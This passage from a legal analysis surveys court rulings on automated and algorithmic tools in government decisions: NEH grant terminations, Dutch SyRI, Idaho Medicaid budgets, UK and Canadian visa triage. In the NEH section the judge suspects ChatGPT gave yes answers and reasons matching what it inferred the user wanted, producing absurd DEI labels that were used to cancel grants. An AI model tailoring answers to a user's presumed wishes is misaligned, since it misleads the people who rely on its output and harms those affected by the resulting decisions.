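A case in New York combined most of these problems. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency, created by Congress in 1965, that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Its chairperson awards grants after receiving recommendations from an expert council. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), other scholarly bodies, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

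In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities went through the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up by executive order to cut spending. Neither had experience in government, grants or judging work in the humanities.

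Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate among those the staff had rated not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read any of the grant applications.

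ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for repairs to the oldest building in Albany, on the ground that they would celebrate Dutch colonial culture, and for a whaling museum that wanted to make its display of a whale skeleton "inclusive". Asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined term makes a yes more likely, and McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to match what it inferred the user wanted. In all, 1,057 of the terminated grants carried a DEI label.

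Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheets he used to prepare the termination lists. He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for picking grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

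He had noticed some of this at the time. On 1 April he emailed Fox that a grant should continue wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden remained in place.

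### Three grounds, and only one about who decided

McMahon held that the terminations were unlawful on three separate grounds.

One was freedom of speech, under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The government may choose its own messages, and Congress may decline to fund whole categories of activity. But NEH grants support private scholars who speak for themselves, and McMahon held that the government could not withdraw grants because it disliked the views it associated with them. She found that it had done this to grants it linked to DEI and to grants it linked to the previous administration. Many of the DEI labels were absurd, but that made no difference because officials had punished a viewpoint they believed the grants expressed.

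Another was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified government discrimination. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay". Many of ChatGPT's explanations rested on little more than a project's connection with a race, religion or sex. It answered yes to a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no to one for veterans and others in West Texas, because that one "focuses on veterans". Fox agreed in his testimony with several of the classifications based on race. The government could not justify them under the strict test for racial distinctions, and McMahon thought it could not do so even under the most lenient test.

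The remaining ground was lack of statutory authority, which depended on who had made the decision. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson power over grants and gave DOGE none, and a president cannot create such a power by executive order. In a separate case about access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory.

So the government had to show that McDonald made the decisions himself and DOGE only advised him. He testified that he "was the final decider". In *Accardi* the board members' similar testimony had won the case, but McMahon found McDonald's irreconcilable with the documents. McDonald had written that the decision was DOGE's, his objections had changed nothing, and he could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep. She called his name on the notices "a fig leaf". She wrote in terms of authority and didn't use the term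 "dictation", but the facts are a plain example of it.

The use of ChatGPT hardly matters to this ground. Even if Fox had read all the applications and carefully written each explanation by hand, DOGE would still have lacked the power to terminate a grant. If McDonald had instead typed the same question into ChatGPT and freely adopted the answers, the right person would have decided, but the free speech and equal protection problems would have remained. He might still have exceeded his powers, because McMahon also read the statute as giving no one authority to cancel grants wholesale for ideological reasons.

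The ruling also allows officials to agree with their advisers most of the time. Past NEH chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, and McMahon described that practice as consistent with the statute. Those recommendations followed expert review, the law gave the council its advisory role, and the chair could refuse, whereas McDonald tried to refuse and couldn't. Most officials who rubber-stamp a recommendation will not leave an email admitting it, which makes the rubber-stamping much harder to prove.

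### Who owns the machine's answers?

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who used to say the devil made her do it. She held that once officials act on an AI tool's labels, those labels are the government's own under the Constitution.

She pointed out that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers to justify the terminations. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not point to one case in which he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. He had also done nothing to make sure the tool would not discriminate by race.

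An agency that buys a scoring tool therefore cannot blame the supplier or the model when the tool sorts people on a forbidden basis and officials act on the result, even if those officials didn't know how the tool reached its answer. Fox didn't know how ChatGPT was interpreting the term DEI, and this counted against the government.

The holding is in tension with *Pintarich*, where an authority successfully disowned its software's output, but the cases differ enough for both to stand. Fox copied the answers into his lists and meant to terminate the grants, whereas the Australian officer never saw the letter and did not intend to cancel the interest. McMahon was also deciding who was responsible for a breach of the constitution, while the Australian judges were deciding whether a decision existed. Still, McMahon's approach is closer to Kerr's, because both would hold an authority to the output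 of a system it chose to use.

### What the ruling left open

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The order did not require the government to pay any money. By 30 June 2026 the agency had begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

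The plaintiffs have their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. McMahon dismissed their claims about the closures in July 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that they appealed that August, and ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* confirms that they were still pursuing the appeal after they won on the grants. The May ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

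The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, because nobody had considered the grants individually. McMahon left that claim until the Supreme Court settles whether a court like hers can hear it, since it would not have won the plaintiffs any further relief. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had raised doubt by suggesting that such claims about terminated grants might belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which deals with money owed under government contracts.

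The arbitrary-and-capricious claim was probably the most important one in the case for decision support in general, because few visa or benefits tools will single out political views, and in most offices the person who signs has the power to decide. A ruling on that claim might have clarified whether an official with full authority may end someone's grant based on a one-line question, a short description and an answer of under 120 characters.

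## May the criteria be kept secret?

British Oxygen knew about the £25 rule, so it could argue against it. The humanities scholars learned how ChatGPT had rated their projects only after they sued. The wedding guest gets a letter saying that the officer was not satisfied she is a genuine visitor. The letter does not mention the score of 82, so she has no reason to suspect that a refusal from four years ago is still the main reason for the outcome. Her next application may therefore try to resolve a doubt that nobody had.

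### A secret policy on detention

Walumba Lumba, a Congolese citizen, was due to leave a British prison in June 2006, but the Home Office intended to deport him and kept him in detention. Its published policy presumed that people in his position would be released unless there was a good reason to hold them. That spring, the press had revealed that the government had released more than 1,000 foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them, and the Home Secretary had lost his job. From April 2006 to September 2008, however, officials followed an unpublished policy of releasing almost nobody. According to New Law Journal, Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment in Lumba's case, found clear evidence that managers had told caseworkers to hide the true reason for detention.

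In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the Home Secretary could have a policy on whom to detain. But it held that the Home Secretary's secret policy was unlawful because it contradicted the published one and came close to a blanket ban on release.

A detainee who relied on the published policy would have tried to show that he was unlikely to abscond or reoffend, but under the secret policy that evidence hardly mattered. He needed to argue that his case was exceptional or that the ban was wrong, but he could not know this. *British Oxygen* requires officials to listen to anyone with something new to say, but people can't tell what would be new to an official if they haven't seen the policy.

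The court did not require publication of every policy. According to Law Gazette's *Damages*, an authority must publish what an affected person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before the decision. For the wedding guest, that would probably include the fact that an earlier refusal counts heavily against her, but not obviously the software's code.

Lumba won only £1 in damages. A majority held that he had been falsely imprisoned but had lost nothing, because officials could lawfully have detained him anyway. People who uncover a secret policy may therefore gain little from suing over it.

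### Disclosing that a tool exists

The visa office could disclose four things about its risk score. It could tell applicants that it uses one, and it could name the criteria, such as past refusals and travel history. It could publish the weights and the cutoff, for instance that a past refusal adds 40 points and that applications scoring above 70 go to the slow queue. It could also publish error rates, showing how often people with high scores turn out to be genuine visitors.

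A case in Arkansas was about the tool's existence. For about 17 years, nurses used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state's human services department began using an algorithm that put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses lost their discretion. The people who sued alleged that their hours fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Some went without food or stayed in soiled clothing.

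The department had published a notice of its new rules for the programme, but the plaintiffs said the notice left out the algorithm. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the law and that the beneficiaries knew about the change anyway. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs would probably win under the state's administrative procedure act and left in place a temporary order protecting their hours, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research site. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 a trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted a proper rule, a decision affecting about 8,000 people. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the judge held the department in contempt the next week for defying that order.

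*Ledgerwood* is a narrow precedent. The department could lawfully have brought back the same algorithm after announcing it properly, and the courts did not decide whether it worked well. Advance notice is still useful because nurses and patients can point out badly designed tiers before anyone loses care.

### Disclosing the criteria

The Dutch government kept the criteria of its fraud-detection system, SyRI, from the public and from the judges reviewing it. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of personal data from tax, benefits and other public files. It gave people points for indicators of possible fraud, and anyone who scored above a cut-off could become the subject of a risk report after a human check. Public bodies could keep the report for two years without telling the person. The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a benefit claimant whose bank balance had grown exponentially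 in a year, but did not disclose the actual indicators, the model or the data used in each project.

In a case brought by civil rights groups, the Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some linking of data. The government told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, but the judges said they could not check this. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could tell whether SyRI was singling out people for being poor or having an immigrant background, and the government had used it only in so-called problem districts. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves either.

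The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the claimants and the people they represented. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The court did not order the government to disclose the risk model, and said the claimants could seek it through a separate administrative procedure. It also suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for some secrecy, and criticised the lack of an independent check before each project. An authority with good reasons for keeping its criteria from the public might therefore satisfy this court by showing them to an independent reviewer.

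Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has been stricter about criteria. According to Monterossi, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country, and many of them complained. *Le contentieux des actes pris sur la base d’algorithmes* (Mancosu, 2019) describes the judgment of 8 April 2019 as the court's first systematic statement on algorithms. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which people must be able to know and judges must be able to review. Nobody could understand how it had allocated the posts, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure.

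The Council of State welcomed algorithms as a way of making administration faster and more efficient, according to Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective*. Lower courts have applied the same approach in disputes over ordinary sums of money. In 2022 a court in Naples considered an algorithm that had recalculated a farm subsidy and produced a demand for repayment. It held that the paying agency had to give reasons that made the algorithm knowable, according to Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania*.

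### Disclosing the weights

Someone who knows the criteria still can't check the calculation without the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho received an annual Medicaid budget for support at home. An assessor recorded their needs, and software calculated the budget from the answers. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making other adjustments. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, it did not explain why. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state called its reasons trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula.

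The plaintiffs got an order restoring their budgets, and the state later agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods. The state still restricted the use of a 20-page booklet that assessors used to score abilities such as copying a circle or asking for food. Participants could look at questions in it but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing.

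In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Winmill ruled on the booklet under due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, which here included their benefits. Assessors copied scores by hand from page to page, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A participant could not prove such an error if the state kept the booklet out of the hearing. Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce a plan for letting people see the relevant pages and use them on appeal.

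He also ordered it to define "health and safety", the standard people had to meet to get a higher budget. The manager who reviewed appeals had been applying her own understanding of the phrase because neither the legislature nor the department had defined it. People appealing had to guess what the criterion meant, even though the state wasn't hiding it.

In Houston, the school district rated teachers partly on scores from SAS, a software company. The software compared the growth in students' test results with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS did not show its equations or code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because this required paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone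 else's score. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still could not reproduce the scores.

In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers in an earlier case, who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. In that case, an explanation of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough, and Smith held that general information about the scoring was not enough for the teachers. He noted that in *State v. Loomis* a Wisconsin court had allowed a proprietary risk score in sentencing, where the score did not determine the sentence.

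Smith let the teachers' due process claim proceed, but he issued no final order because the two sides settled that October. He dismissed their claim that the scores were too flawed to use at all, since the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". By his reasoning, a crude score that teachers could check might have been lawful.

Both American cases concerned benefits or jobs that people already had. A foreigner applying for a visitor visa usually has no such property right, so the wedding guest could rely on the reasoning in those cases but probably couldn't make the same constitutional claim.

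### An explanation instead of a formula

European Union law puts more emphasis on whether the person can understand the result. An Austrian woman, known as CK in the judgment, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned her down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that any further details were trade secrets.

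In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law entitled a woman scored by a company to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by a Viennese court had thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated for other people. A company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must let the person understand which of her data it used. The judges added that the national court might accept an account of how different data would have changed the result.

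The visa office might therefore tell the wedding guest that she would have scored 42 without the old refusal. She could act on that much more easily than on a page of equations, because she would know to explain the refusal. But the explanation would not show her whether the software had calculated the score correctly, which the Houston teachers wanted to know.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The earlier SCHUFA judgment extends that category to scores that someone else draws on strongly, but a decision that an officer really makes falls outside it. CK also asked for her explanation after the refusal, whereas *Lumba* requires that people have enough information to argue their case before the decision.

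### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The Dutch government said it kept SyRI's model secret because people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. The publisher of the Idaho booklet made a similar argument about "teaching to the test".

The argument for secrecy is serious where people can easily change what the tool measures without changing what the agency cares about. One published SyRI example was a person who rented several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who knew this could register the vehicles in a cousin's name, and one who knew the cut-off could stay just below it.

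The case for secrecy is much weaker for other criteria. The wedding guest can't erase her earlier visa refusal. If she learns that the office trusts statements obtained directly from a bank and sends some, the office gets better evidence. Secrecy may also do little to stop organised cheating. An agent who handles hundreds of visa applications can work out from the results what the software counts against applicants, while an honest applicant with one refusal letter can't.

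The argument therefore supports withholding some weights and cut-offs more than withholding all the criteria. It also gives an authority little reason to keep the details from a court that can keep them confidential. In Idaho, Winmill decided that the risk of wrongly cutting a disabled person's support outweighed the publisher's concerns.

### When a vendor owns the code

A vendor may have spent years developing its software, and competitors could copy what it discloses. Courts have generally tried to protect vendors without letting the secrecy disadvantage the affected person.

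Smith did not require SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm denies people due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The school district would have to stop using the scores for dismissals or find a supplier willing to disclose more. Idaho later faced a similar choice over another assessment tool. Lutz (2023) reports in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that a judge ruled the state must give people the user manual for their budget appeals or find a new vendor. The state asked the court to reconsider and lost again, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

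Limited disclosure is another option. Winmill suggested that Idaho could release only the booklet's scoring pages and worksheets, with a court order restricting their use. The EU court requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests in each case to decide how much the person may see. The EU court held that this requirement rules out a law like the one Austria had, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

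*Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a comparative study, explains that Austrian authorities can still refuse access to source code in a case file to protect trade secrets. This is consistent with the EU ruling, which requires an intelligible explanation but not the full algorithm.

These rules can prevent agencies from using tools they want. After the Houston settlement, AFT, the national teachers' union, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. But the district, unlike its teachers, could have negotiated for access to the calculations before signing the contract.

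### Disclosing the error rates

None of these rulings directly ordered an agency to publish its tool's error rate, although *K.W.* shows how revealing such figures can be. Idaho started building its budget tool with 3,512 records, but its software could use only 733. One of the faulty records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the finished tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little money. Staff used to review disputed budgets and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had abolished that step.

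Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that using it breached due process, and ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly. The Hague court also faulted the Dutch government because outsiders could not see how officials had validated SyRI. Under these rulings, an agency may have to measure its errors, or show a court how it checked the tool, even if it doesn't have to publish an error rate.

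A published error rate could help the wedding guest's lawyer show that the software wrongly flags many people with one old refusal, a pattern she could never find from her own file. It would not explain why she scored 82.

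## How have courts treated automated triage?

The wedding guest's score put her file in the slow queue, and an officer then refused her a visa. If she goes to court, the visa office will say that the software only sorted the files and that an officer decided hers. Canadian judges have generally accepted this kind of argument. The British government withdrew its visa sorting tool before a judge could consider the argument there.

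### Why sorting is hard to review

In judicial review, a court usually examines a decision. When software puts an application in a queue, nobody has refused the applicant anything yet, so a challenge at that point looks premature. Once an officer has refused the application, the court concentrates on the refusal and the reasons for it, which may not mention the queue.

Triage is also sensible. An office with a million applications can't examine them all closely, and a good manager would give the doubtful ones more time even without a computer. But officers find more problems in the files they examine more closely. If the office then uses those findings to decide who needs scrutiny, its earlier sorting can produce the evidence for sorting the same way again.

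Suppose 5,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 10% of each group are ineligible. Officers examine the first group closely and catch 80% of its ineligible applicants. They examine the second group lightly and catch 20%.

| | First country (close scrutiny) | Second country (light scrutiny) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ineligible | 500 | 500 |
| Refused | 400 (8%) | 100 (2%) |
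| Ineligible but granted a visa | 100 | 400 |

Software trained on these refusals would rate applicants from the first country as four times as risky, although the two groups are equally eligible. Officers would then keep examining the first group closely, and next year's records would show the same difference. This can happen without prejudice, since the office could have picked the first country by tossing a coin. The example assumes that officers never refuse an eligible person. If closer scrutiny leads to some mistaken refusals, the gap widens.

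The office also trusts the wrong group. Of the people who received visas, about 2% from the first country were ineligible (100 of 4,600), compared with about 8% from the second (400 of 4,900). The office could discover this by closely examining 500 random files from each country, which should produce about 40 refusals in each sample, but an applicant can't run that test.

### Britain's streaming tool

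From 2015, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. An assistant entered the applicant's data, the software produced a colour, and an officer decided whether to grant the visa. Much of the public evidence about how officers used the colours comes from David Bolt, then the independent inspector of the immigration system.

Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, warned that the streaming tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". Managers expected each officer to make 70 to 75 visitor visa decisions a day. In Istanbul the daily average peaked at 137 in November 2016, or just over three minutes per decision. Quality checks concentrated on decisions that went against the tool's colour rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one,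 so officers who agreed with the tool attracted little attention. Bolt thought this overlooked confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount evidence against it.

Officers did not treat a red rating as an automatic refusal, however. In Croydon in early 2017, they granted nearly half of the red visit applications and over 80% of the amber ones, and refused fewer than 4% of the green ones. Bolt (2020, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*) watched a later version of the tool in use and was confident that officers assessed red files individually, but was less sure about green files, because Croydon was granting 99.5% of them. This finding would be hard to use in a legal challenge, because the applicants who may not have been considered individually were the ones who got their visas.

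The different grant rates don't prove that the colours influenced anyone. If the tool were accurate and officers ignored it, they would still refuse more red applications, because more of those applicants would be ineligible. To measure any influence, someone would have to show officers the same files with different colours.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British charity, sought judicial review of the Home Office's immigration "streaming tool" with help from Foxglove, a legal campaign group. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) sets out their arguments. The Equality Act restricts discrimination by nationality, but a minister may authorise officials to examine applications from some nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation and kept a list of nationalities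 whose applicants automatically got a red rating.

A nationality could be added to the list because of "adverse events", which included overstaying and refused visa applications. Since officers refused applications rated red more often, being on the list could help keep a nationality there. The claimants argued that this was irrational. They also argued that the colours affected outcomes, although the minister had authorised only closer examination. To support this, they cited Bolt's 2017 report as finding that the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, but Bolt had described this only as a risk, which the Home Office strongly disputed.

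The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory. But on 3 August 2020 its lawyers wrote that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and that officials would not consider nationality in the meantime. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. JCWI said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The claimants got the tool switched off but did not obtain a judgment that others can rely on.

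The case therefore left open how much a rating may influence an officer before its designers have in effect made the decision, as the Minister of Agriculture did in *Lavender*. It also left open whether permission to examine some applicants more closely covers a warning colour that officers see while deciding. The feedback argument was probably the claimants' strongest, because it did not depend on what any officer was thinking. They would still have had to show that the feedback loop mattered in practice, and the Home Office had not revealed how heavily the tool weighted each factor.

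An "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the streaming tool in 2020. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* examined it in the winter of 2022–23 and found that it "would appear to be compliant with equality laws", but no court has confirmed this.

### What Chinook does

The Canadian litigation is mostly about Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed in 2018. Chinook arranges information from IRCC's case management system in columns, so that an officer can look at many applications on one spreadsheet. It also supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

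*Chinook*, a guide to the tool by the Canadian immigration lawyer Meurrens, quotes a message that officers see when they open the spreadsheet. The message warns that the spreadsheet "does not replace reviewing documents" and asks officers to write their own note if the ready-made notes don't reflect their reasons for refusing.

Chinook also does a little triage. Officers can enter risk indicators to alert colleagues to a trend or concern, and keywords to mark an application for faster processing. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) gives weddings as an example of such a keyword.

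The department says Chinook doesn't use AI, contain a decision-making algorithm or recommend decisions. It measured an efficiency gain of 18–30% in a sample of overseas offices and says reviews are no less thorough. That is possible, because some of the gain came from officers spending less time waiting for slow computer systems. But Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argues that whether a tool counts as AI matters less than whether it influences an officer's reasoning. This seems right for judicial review, since a spreadsheet can leave out the agent's confession as easily as an AI summary can.

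### Four rulings in ten weeks

Prehar reports in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that many challenges to Chinook ended in settlements before 2023. In *Ocran* (2022), the Federal Court left open whether a record was deficient because the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets. It then decided four cases between March and June 2023.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted a work permit to start an elevator installation business. An officer found the business plan speculative and refused the permit. Haghshenas argued that the Chinook software was AI and that a decision made with it could not be reasonable until the government explained how it worked. In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but treated this as irrelevant because an officer had made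 the decision. Justice Brown said the court's job was to ask whether the decision was reasonable, and that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

That statement is too broad if taken literally. Fettering and dictation are largely about process, and good reasons for refusing the gravel pit would not have made the housing minister's decision in *Lavender* lawful. But the court had little information about Chinook, and Prehar notes that the government had not rebutted the claims about it. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) read the case more narrowly, as holding that a general objection to the tool is not enough.

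Afzal Raja, who had run a restaurant in Iran for 30 years, applied for a permit to open one in a small Ontario town. He argued that the Chinook tool let officers produce notes in "a fraction of the time" a proper assessment would take. In May 2023 the Federal Court rejected this argument because he had no evidence linking the tool to any unfairness in his own case. The officer had wrongly written that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, which could be a sign of hasty reading, but Justice Ahmed considered the error too minor to undermine the decision.

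The next two applicants won. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA in Canada and had a letter from his employer promising a higher position afterwards. The officer discounted the letter partly because it did not mention a pay rise. In June 2023 the Federal Court noted that much of the officer's explanation was boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said that boilerplate "is not in itself objectionable", as long as the officer has considered the facts. But he found this officer's reasons "devoid of logic" and quashed the refusal.

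Five days later, the same judge decided the case of Kimia Khosravi, who had left engineering for tourism. She planned to build a hotel on family land in northern Iran and applied to study hotel management. The officer answered in three stock sentences, calling the course redundant given her earlier studies and work, though she had never studied hotel management or run a hotel. The Federal Court inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and "generated boilerplate reasons by ticking boxes". Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

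Safarian and Khosravi compared what they had sent with what the officer wrote, so they did not have to prove how Chinook worked. Any applicant with a copy of the file can make the same comparison.

### Mehrara and the missing spreadsheet

*Mehrara* (2024) is the most detailed ruling on Chinook. Fatemah Mehrara had studied chemical engineering and run a production business in Iran until the pandemic stopped it. She wanted to take a management degree in Canada and bring her son. An officer refused her application, partly because bringing her son would weaken her ties to Iran, and partly because the officer did not see why a self-employed person would need the degree. According to the file notes, the officer had processed the application with the help of Chinook.

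Mehrara's lawyers argued that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion. They noted that the officer had not produced the training manuals and that her sworn statement closely resembled another officer's in a similar case. They also calculated that she had too little time to review the file. Justice Battista of the Federal Court (2024) called these concerns speculative, because a lawyer might have supplied the similar wording and the calculation rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. In the New York detention case, by contrast, the judge inferred a policy from thousands of release decisions. It is much harder to show from a single file that an officer no longer felt free to decide.

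The lawyers also asked the court to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence in every case involving Chinook. Justice Battista refused, reasoning that officers would otherwise have to analyse every document in writing, and that applicants could overcome the presumption without much difficulty when the reasons ignored something important. Mehrara won on this basis because the officer had not explained why taking her son but leaving her husband behind would make her less likely to return, or addressed the detailed study plan in which she explained why she needed the degree.

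Her lawyers also complained that the record was incomplete. The department deleted Chinook's output every day, so the court never saw the officer's working notes or the spreadsheet. Battista held that neither was relevant to this case. The notes were temporary reminders that the final reasons replaced, and apart from the notes, the spreadsheet only rearranged information held elsewhere in the department's systems. Mehrara's real complaint was that the reasons did not match her evidence, and the court could judge that without Chinook's output.

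The judge took the risk indicators more seriously. William Tao, an immigration lawyer and researcher, described in a statement a tool that scans all incoming temporary resident applications. It looks for patterns that algorithms have found in past applications with bad outcomes, such as those in which officers later found a misrepresentation. A specialist officer decides whether to investigate a match and passes the results to the officer handling the application. The department can also turn these patterns into risk indicators in Chinook.

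These patterns could create the same feedback as in the two-country example. If officers investigate mainly people who match a pattern, most of the misrepresentation they find will be among those people. Battista accepted that problematic indicators could lead to bias or improper considerations, although there was evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias check between the scanning tool and Chinook. In Mehrara's file, the entry for risk indicators was "N/A", and the officer testified that she didn't know what risk indicators were, so the indicators had played no part.

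At the end of the judgment, Battista warned that the department's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". Another case might depend on the deleted material, particularly if the file contained a risk indicator. The judge added that the duty to justify the use of public power "would be hollow" if nobody had a basic understanding of how officials used that power.

Under the ruling, the court will treat Chinook's output as irrelevant unless applicants can connect it to an error, but the department may have deleted the evidence of that connection. Battista said applicants should first formally request the material. If nothing is left to produce, the court can consider the gap when deciding whether the refusal was justified. Mehrara's lawyers had not made the request because they thought it pointless. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary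 on the case, concludes that judicial review is not the best way to find out how governments use technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to the law.

### After Mehrara

Later rulings have followed the same approach. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), as described by the legal news site Mondaq, the applicant argued that an officer must have relied on software because the reasons for refusing each family member were similar. The court replied that the applications rested on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that an applicant would in any case need "clear evidence" that Chinook had caused a problem.

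Mondaq suggests this may be a new, higher standard of proof. It could also just be a firmer statement of *Raja*, where the applicant also had no evidence of a connection.

In *Kamyab* (January 2026), the Federal Court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of work permits for entrepreneurs, according to *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026). Karas and Asadi's survey of the Chinook cases was published that July, but the most recent ruling it covers is still *Mehrara*.

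### Canada's triage of visitor visas

Canada also has a machine-learning system that sorts visitor visa applications. It resembles the British streaming tool more than Chinook does. The government has told Parliament that the system is AI, according to openparliament.ca. The department tried it with online applications from China in 2018 and extended it to all overseas visitor visa applications in January 2022.

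The system automatically approves routine applicants' eligibility. An officer then checks their admissibility, including any criminality, and makes the final decision. The other applications go to officers, sorted by complexity. IRCC (2022) stresses that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

In 2020, Daly compared the Canadian and British systems in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*. The Canadian labels describe how complex a file is, while the British colours described how risky the applicant was, so Daly saw no obvious trigger for confirmation bias in the Canadian design. Daly added that there could still be a problem if the complexity label affected how closely officers examined the file.

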